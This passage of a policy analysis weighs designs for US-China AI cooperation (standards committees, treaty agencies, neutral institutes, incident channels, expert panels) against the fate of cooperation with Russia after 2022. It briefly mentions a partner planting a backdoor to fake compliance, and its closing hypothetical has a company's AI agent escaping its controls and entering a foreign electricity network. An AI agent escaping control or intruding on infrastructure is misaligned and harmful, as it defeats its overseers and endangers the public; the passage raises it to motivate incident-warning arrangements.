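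Membership gives Russia a way into international work on AI that Western governments cannot close. The organisation does little for cooperation between rivals. A break between the United States and China would hardly affect it, because the United States is not a member. It looks somewhat like JINR in its early years, though Brazil and Indonesia make its membership politically broader. Some members do have strained relations, such as China and Vietnam, which have competing claims in the South China Sea.

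### The standards committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. It agrees on definitions, testing methods and management rules that companies can use in any country. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how organisations should manage their development and use of AI.

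ISO and the IEC are associations of national standards bodies and are not based on a treaty between states. The American body provides the secretariat for their AI committee, and the Chinese and Russian bodies take part. Experts acting in a personal capacity write the drafts in working groups, and the national bodies then vote on them. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Neither the United States nor China can therefore veto a draft alone.

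American export controls have already disrupted standards work between the United States and China. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on a list of businesses that need a licence to receive American technology. Some American companies then held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they were unsure what they could lawfully tell its engineers. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that allowed them to share technology for standards work, an exemption like the one that joint work at ITER needed.

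The American government had a commercial reason to grant one, since companies that stay quiet leave their competitors to write the standards. Of all the forms of AI cooperation, the standards committees are therefore where a country would most clearly hurt itself by leaving. Published standards would remain usable, so the harm would build up over years as others wrote new ones.

### How quickly each could stop

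The table applies the same questions to all six arrangements.

| Body | Legal basis | Who can stop it, and how fast | Lost the next day | What crosses borders | Members sit for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Separate statements by the two governments | Either government, at once | A regular meeting and, once the channel works, early warnings | Officials and information | States |
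| Network of testing institutes | Joint aims, no treaty | Each member for its own part, at once | Shared work on testing methods | Staff and methods | Governments, through their institutes |
| International AI Safety Report | A commission from governments at a summit | Britain could end its secretariat; others can only withdraw support | Little until the next edition is due | Experts' time and drafts | Writers for themselves, advisers for states |
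| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | A majority in the Assembly, after a vote | Little until the next report is due | Experts' time and evidence | Themselves |
| Shanghai organisation | Treaty | Its member states, under the treaty | Little so far | Officials; perhaps technology later | States |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Rules of two associations | Each national body for its own part; export controls can disrupt it sooner | A say in new standards | Experts, drafts and membership fees | National bodies, but working-group experts for themselves |

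The US-China dialogue most resembles forums like the Arctic Council, which members can pause by issuing a statement. It is weaker than the Arctic Council was, because it has only two members and no permanent working groups. If it stopped now, the two governments would also have very little unfinished work to resume. The network of institutes is about as easy to leave, but it has a programme of technical work.

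Only the UN panel has anything like a fixed term, because its experts serve for three years whatever their governments think of its findings. That term does not oblige the United States or China to do anything. The Shanghai treaty may create firmer obligations, but not between those two countries.

The United States and China share no AI laboratory, data centre or store of equipment that would be hard to divide. They have no joint AI project in which one country supplies something the other could not replace, as Russia does with the Space Station's engines. Their AI industries depend on each other through chips and published research, but both governments are trying to reduce that dependence. Bessent said in November that the United States did not want to cut its economic ties with China, only to "de-risk" them.

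## Designs for AI cooperation tested against the record

The United States and China could leave their present AI dialogue within a day. Several authors have proposed more ambitious cooperation, and they mostly explain what rivals would gain from it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how an agreement to restrict AI development would end.

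Five designs cover most of the possibilities: a facility whose partners each run an essential part, a treaty organisation that cannot expel members, a separate institute in a neutral state, a narrow channel between two governments, and a panel of scientists who serve as individuals. Unless a comparison between a design and a Russian case is credited to a named author, it is an inference from what happened after 2022.

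### What rivals could safely work on

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research by the risk that joint work in each could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | A risk they identify | Their judgement |
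|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | A partner could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States and companies may bend standards to their own advantage | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could misuse the machines or tamper with them | Harder |
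| Evaluations | Joint tests of what models can do | Techniques that reveal a model's full abilities can also improve it | Harder |

Verification is a good candidate for cooperation because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. The paper compares it with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only sensors of an agreed resolution. Its best historical example of safe sharing is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

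Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station and ITER as examples of rivals pooling money and expertise, but they study the risks of cooperating, not whether the cooperation would last. Reducing those risks conflicts with making cooperation last. Partners who have agreed on a definition can each keep using it after a break, so they lose little if they part. A shared computing cluster would give them more to lose, but they could also use it to do each other more damage.

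### A facility neither partner can run alone

The economist Stephen Roach, in *From Russia With Love*, argues that the International Space Station survived because its partners had designed it for "codependence". He wants the United States and China to build the same codependence into joint work on AI and other large projects, with shared laboratories, shared datasets, and staff whose credentials both countries accept. He also criticises their 1979 science agreement, which is not binding and comes up for renewal every five years. The version they signed in December 2024 excludes AI.

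The station supports his main point, although he credits friendship between the crews more than the evidence justifies. ExoMars counts against that point, since heavy dependence on both sides did not save the mission.

A joint AI data centre would probably be more like ExoMars than the International Space Station. Its operators could save their work and switch it off without endangering anyone, as Germany did with the eROSITA telescope. The partners would lose money and research time, but governments accepted such losses in 2022.

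Some authors have proposed a much stronger form of dependence for AI. In the version Finke describes, countries that sign an agreement would hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could stop the others' AI development by withholding its key, so a break would cause immediate harm. Russia could not let the International Space Station fall without losing its own segment, but a government could withhold a key without directly damaging its own data centres. Its main reason to hesitate would be fear of retaliation. In a crisis, each side would have a strong motive to build secret data centres that needed no key, so this design might make a rupture more dangerous. Finke's analysis assumes that no such key system exists.

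Codependent partners have to live with each other's failures. NASA could not order Russia to repair the leaking tunnel on the station. In a split AI facility, an American team might similarly have to rely on Chinese staff to fix a security hole, or a Chinese team on American staff, while each side suspected the other of having put it there.

### A treaty organisation that cannot expel members

Many proposals for a treaty organisation take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Robinson (2025) wants the United States and China to begin negotiating at once and to set up an initial International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Klein and Patrick (2024) examined the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons.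 In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament.

Inspection is the difficult part of the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. An AI agency might still count chips or check how developers used them, but it would learn much less about what the resulting AI systems could do. Such checks are one of the areas Bucknall and colleagues favour, though the methods are at an early stage.

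ITER is the best evidence for leaving an expulsion clause out of an AI treaty, because Russia kept both its seat and its work there. Omitting the clause may not be enough, since ICES members suspended Russia even though their treaty didn't provide for it. An AI treaty would also have to protect a member's work as well as its seat, and the European XFEL's rules did not protect both. The drawback is that a member that cannot be removed may also be able to block decisions, as Russia can when ITER's members vote on extending their agreement.

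An organisation built around the United States and China should probably plan for either country leaving rather than being expelled, because neither could easily outvote the other. Two recent texts take opposite approaches to this risk.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with no end date that makes leaving very hard. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and spend those months helping the other members certify that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. If it tried to develop such AI after leaving, the others could still act against it. Under the Space Station agreement, Canada has a milder duty to help its partners if it leaves.

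Finke argues that leaving should be easier, because states may change their minds about AI quickly and a state that cannot leave lawfully is more likely to break the agreement. He recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after only four months' notice.

He derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The members should be able to withdraw before that country overtakes them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period for withdrawal could safely be no longer than that. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

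Finke's reasoning is sound for a treaty that stops its members from training larger models, because a member bound for too long could fall behind. It applies much less to an office that exchanges warnings or test methods, since membership does not slow anyone's AI development. Such an office could require a year's notice of withdrawal without putting much burden on its members.

The Russian cases offer little guidance on how hard it should be to leave an agreement, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging for stricter exit rules. The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons programme and accepted the UN sanctions that followed.

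### An institute in a neutral state

Supporters of a separate research institute often call it a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay that argues for an IAEA for AI instead, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some would test models, some would protect Europe's supply of computing power, and others would build frontier models.

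Several proposals are for cooperation among allies. In the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, the first members would be EU and neighbouring states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later in outer tiers with less access to sensitive technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs its international agency with an American-led partnership of allies. These plans might work well, but they would not keep rivals in contact.

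A separate legal identity and a neutral host are meant to keep a shared institute out of its members' quarrels. The Dubna institute is some evidence that this works, since its international status probably helped it keep its agreement with CERN.

CERN is the best evidence against relying on a neutral host, because it is headquartered in Switzerland and still ended its agreement with Russia. A neutral location would not change how the members vote, though it would help with visas and might stop one country from gradually taking over the institute, as Russia has largely done in Dubna.

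Anyone proposing such an institute therefore needs to decide what its members can vote to end, and by what majority. If the United States and China each led a group of members, a two-thirds rule could stop either group from removing the other. The two sides would still have to agree on who else could join, which might be harder than agreeing on a host city.

The cost depends on what the institute does. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* puts the budget for competitive computing at €30 to 35 billion over three years, roughly ten times the total budget of the FAIR accelerator in Germany. An institute that only developed tests would need far less. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) describes a smaller institution, with its own laboratory at an established university.

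Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN is the wrong model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, because particle physics is science, whereas companies would use AGI mainly for commerce. It proposes Intelsat instead, the organisation that countries set up to own a worldwide satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and proposes giving one international project an effective monopoly on developing AGI.

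Forethought has identified a weakness of the CERN model, since a shared commercial service could create the daily dependence that a physics laboratory lacks. But Intelsat is a poor precedent for cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out during the Cold War and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A monopoly on AGI would also require the leading country to give up its lead, which is far more than any partner gave up for the International Space Station or ITER.

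### A narrow channel for a shared danger

A channel between two states would be much less demanding. The governments would use it only to exchange warnings about AI incidents or to agree on how to test models. The narrow scope is meant to protect the channel, because governments can keep it going without settling their other disputes.

The Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission shows that cooperation on a narrow subject can continue through years of war and sanctions. Every autumn, the two countries have to make a decision that neither can make well alone. A narrow subject is not enough if no government suffers soon after the work stops, as the Arctic science agreement shows.

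An incident channel has no such deadline. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In a year without serious incidents, the channel might go unused, and officials could let it decay without noticing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. That could serve as a backup, but it also gives each government an excuse to neglect the AI channel.

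Adding joint work on test methods would make the channel more useful in quiet periods. Developers release new models every few months and old tests become too easy, so the two countries' engineers would have regular reasons to meet. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of dangerous skills can reveal sensitive information, for example about cyberattacks. They consider tests for false or biased content safer to share. The partners could begin with those, although they are less relevant to the incidents the channel is for.

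A channel of this kind costs little. Its main drawback is embarrassment, since a government would have to tell a rival that one of its own companies had lost control of a model. Governments would also need to agree on a threshold for reporting. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses this problem and cites the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That convention covers accidents that may send radiation across a border, where other countries' instruments can detect it. An AI system's intrusion may leave no sign of where it came from, so a warning from the responsible government would be more valuable than in the nuclear case, but that government could also hide the incident more easily.

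### Scientists who serve as individuals

A panel of individual experts has no national delegations for governments to withdraw. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that research contacts last longer when they do not depend on leaders. U.S.–China climate cooperation relied on senior politicians and shrank sharply when the first Trump administration withdrew its support. The AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has held twelve rounds since it began in October 2019.

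This comparison is useful but shows only that unofficial talks can continue despite political neglect. The two governments have not completely broken off relations at any point since 2019. Talks between two think tanks are also much easier to continue than joint work on emissions, because they require little from anyone involved.

CERN's treatment of individuals is better evidence for this design, because physicists from Russian institutes could stay if they found an employer elsewhere. The cases against it are more serious. ICES suspended Russian experts along with the official delegates, and the arrest of Aleksei Dudarev showed that a government can still punish its own scientists. Scientists therefore bear some of the harm under this design.

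Such a panel also has little power to obtain evidence. It can review published research and describe past incidents, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or its logs. If the United States and China stopped cooperating, the panel could probably still publish, though perhaps without the people who know most about one side's systems.

### Where the comparison with Russia breaks down

The Russian cases involve spacecraft, magnets and fish, and AI differs from these in ways that mostly make cooperation easier to end.

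**Software can be copied.** A partner that leaves a joint software project can take all the code and carry on alone immediately, whereas neither NASA nor Roscosmos could leave the International Space Station with a working copy of it. For partners to keep depending on each other for AI software, it would have to need something that is constantly renewed, such as new tests, fresh incident data or access to hardware.

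**AI is more dual-use than a fusion reactor.** Critics of the Dubna institute have to rely on indirect links, through training courses and shared computing, to argue that its work might help missile makers. The same AI model, however, may write business software and attack a network. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way will object to joint work long before relations break down. Some safety research has a similar problem, since Bucknall and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more capable.

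**Private companies hold most of the technology.** ITER's members order parts from their own industries and give those parts to the project. Governments could similarly pay AI companies for access or require it by law, but the companies compete with each other and may refuse to show their best models to a foreign government. Companies that did take part could lobby for the cooperation to continue, as fishing fleets do in Norway.

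**Export controls already restrict the chips that a joint facility would need.** The EU exempted ITER from sanctions in 2022, when the project was 16 years old and its magnets were nearly finished, but an American-Chinese facility would need an exemption before anyone could build it. The latest US rules also cover data centres abroad, so putting the machines in a neutral country might not avoid them. Brookings lists chip controls and China's access to American models among the questions the current dialogue still has to address.

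Five years, the length of a CERN-style term, is a long time in AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, less than an eighth of that. Even the two countries' trade truce was extended by only two months in September. Short terms suit the technology but give politicians frequent chances to let an agreement lapse. The fisheries commission avoids this problem because it sets new quotas every year under treaties from the 1970s.

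**The main partners would be fighting each other.** Most governments that broke with Russia in 2022 were reacting to its attack on a third country. Russia usually wanted to stay, and groups of states that had time to argue and vote made many of the decisions. In a rupture between the United States and China, perhaps over Taiwan, both might want to leave at once, and no larger group could keep the project going. The closest case is Ukraine and Russia, which worked together in the Dubna institute until Ukraine stopped taking part in 2022. Norway and the Soviet Union reached their 1977 fisheries deal in a tense year, but their dispute was far less serious than a war.

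One reader who replied to Roach makes the related objection that the station was a limited project with high sunk costs, whereas AI is also an industry, a military capability and a source of economic power. The reader expects two partly overlapping technology blocs. That forecast is more convincing than Roach's hope for large joint AI projects, but it leaves room for small arrangements that neither bloc would regard as a concession.

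### A worked example: an incident office when relations break

Suppose two rival states, A and B, run a joint office in a neutral country. It passes on warnings about AI incidents and maintains a set of tests that both states use. Their agreement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and lasts five years. On 1 March 2030 their navies exchange fire and relations collapse, but the clash does not become a full war. The agreement could contain either of these sets of clauses.

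| | Weak clauses | Strong clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Separate statements by A and B | A treaty, with exemptions already in both countries' sanctions and export laws |
| Who may send a warning | A minister | The officer on duty |
| Money | Yearly transfers from both governments | Each state pays its own staff, and the host's bank holds two years' rent |
| Suspension | Either state may stop everything at once | Either state may stop joint testing, but not warnings |
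| Leaving early | No notice | One year's notice, with warnings continuing until the end |
| End of the five years | The agreement expires unless both sign again | It renews unless one state gives six months' notice |

On the first day under the weak clauses, A's foreign ministry announces a pause and tells its staff to stop talking to B's, without breaking any promise. B does the same within hours, partly to avoid looking weak, and the office is empty by evening.

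Under the strong clauses, A's government also wants to show that it is angry. It suspends the joint testing, which gives it something to announce, but leaves the warning desk open. The two duty officers exchange their daily test message at midnight. A could still order its officer to stay silent, but it would be breaking a treaty, and B would know by the next morning.

**The first month.** On 13 March, a company in country A is testing an AI agent when the agent escapes its controls and enters the network of an electricity supplier in country B. The company tells its own government that afternoon.

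Under the weak clauses, a minister in A has to decide whether to warn a hostile state. Lawyers are unsure whether the new export ban covers the technical details, and the office's bank has frozen its account. Three days later, B discovers the intrusion on its own. B cannot tell whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack on its power supply, and its armed forces are already on alert.

Under the strong clauses, the duty officer sends B the time of the escape, the affected addresses and a way to recognise the agent's traffic. B's engineers can compare these with their own records within hours. They may still suspect that A is disguising an attack as an accident, especially so soon after a naval clash. Accurate earlier warnings and an agreed format that includes details B can check would help. Even if B remained suspicious, the warning would give its leaders a reason to wait before retaliating.

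The first renewal date is 31 December 2032, when the five years end. Under the weak clauses, someone has to propose a new agreement with the enemy and sign it in public. If neither leader wants to, the office closes without anyone deciding to close it, even if officials on both sides want to keep it.

Under the strong clauses, a state that wants to end the agreement at that date must give notice by the end of June 2032. If neither state does, the office continues until the end of 2037. The same rule kept CERN's agreement with Dubna in force, though in that case a government needed 15 others to agree before it could give notice, whereas A or B can give it alone. The clause helps only if both governments are indifferent to continuing or mildly in favour of it.

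By then the joint testing has been suspended for 28 months. That half of the office still formally exists, but its shared tests are probably useless for current models. The drafters could have reduced the damage by putting the tests in a technical annex that engineers update every few months without ministers' approval, and by letting the engineers exchange updates in writing during a suspension, as the Arctic Council's working groups did.
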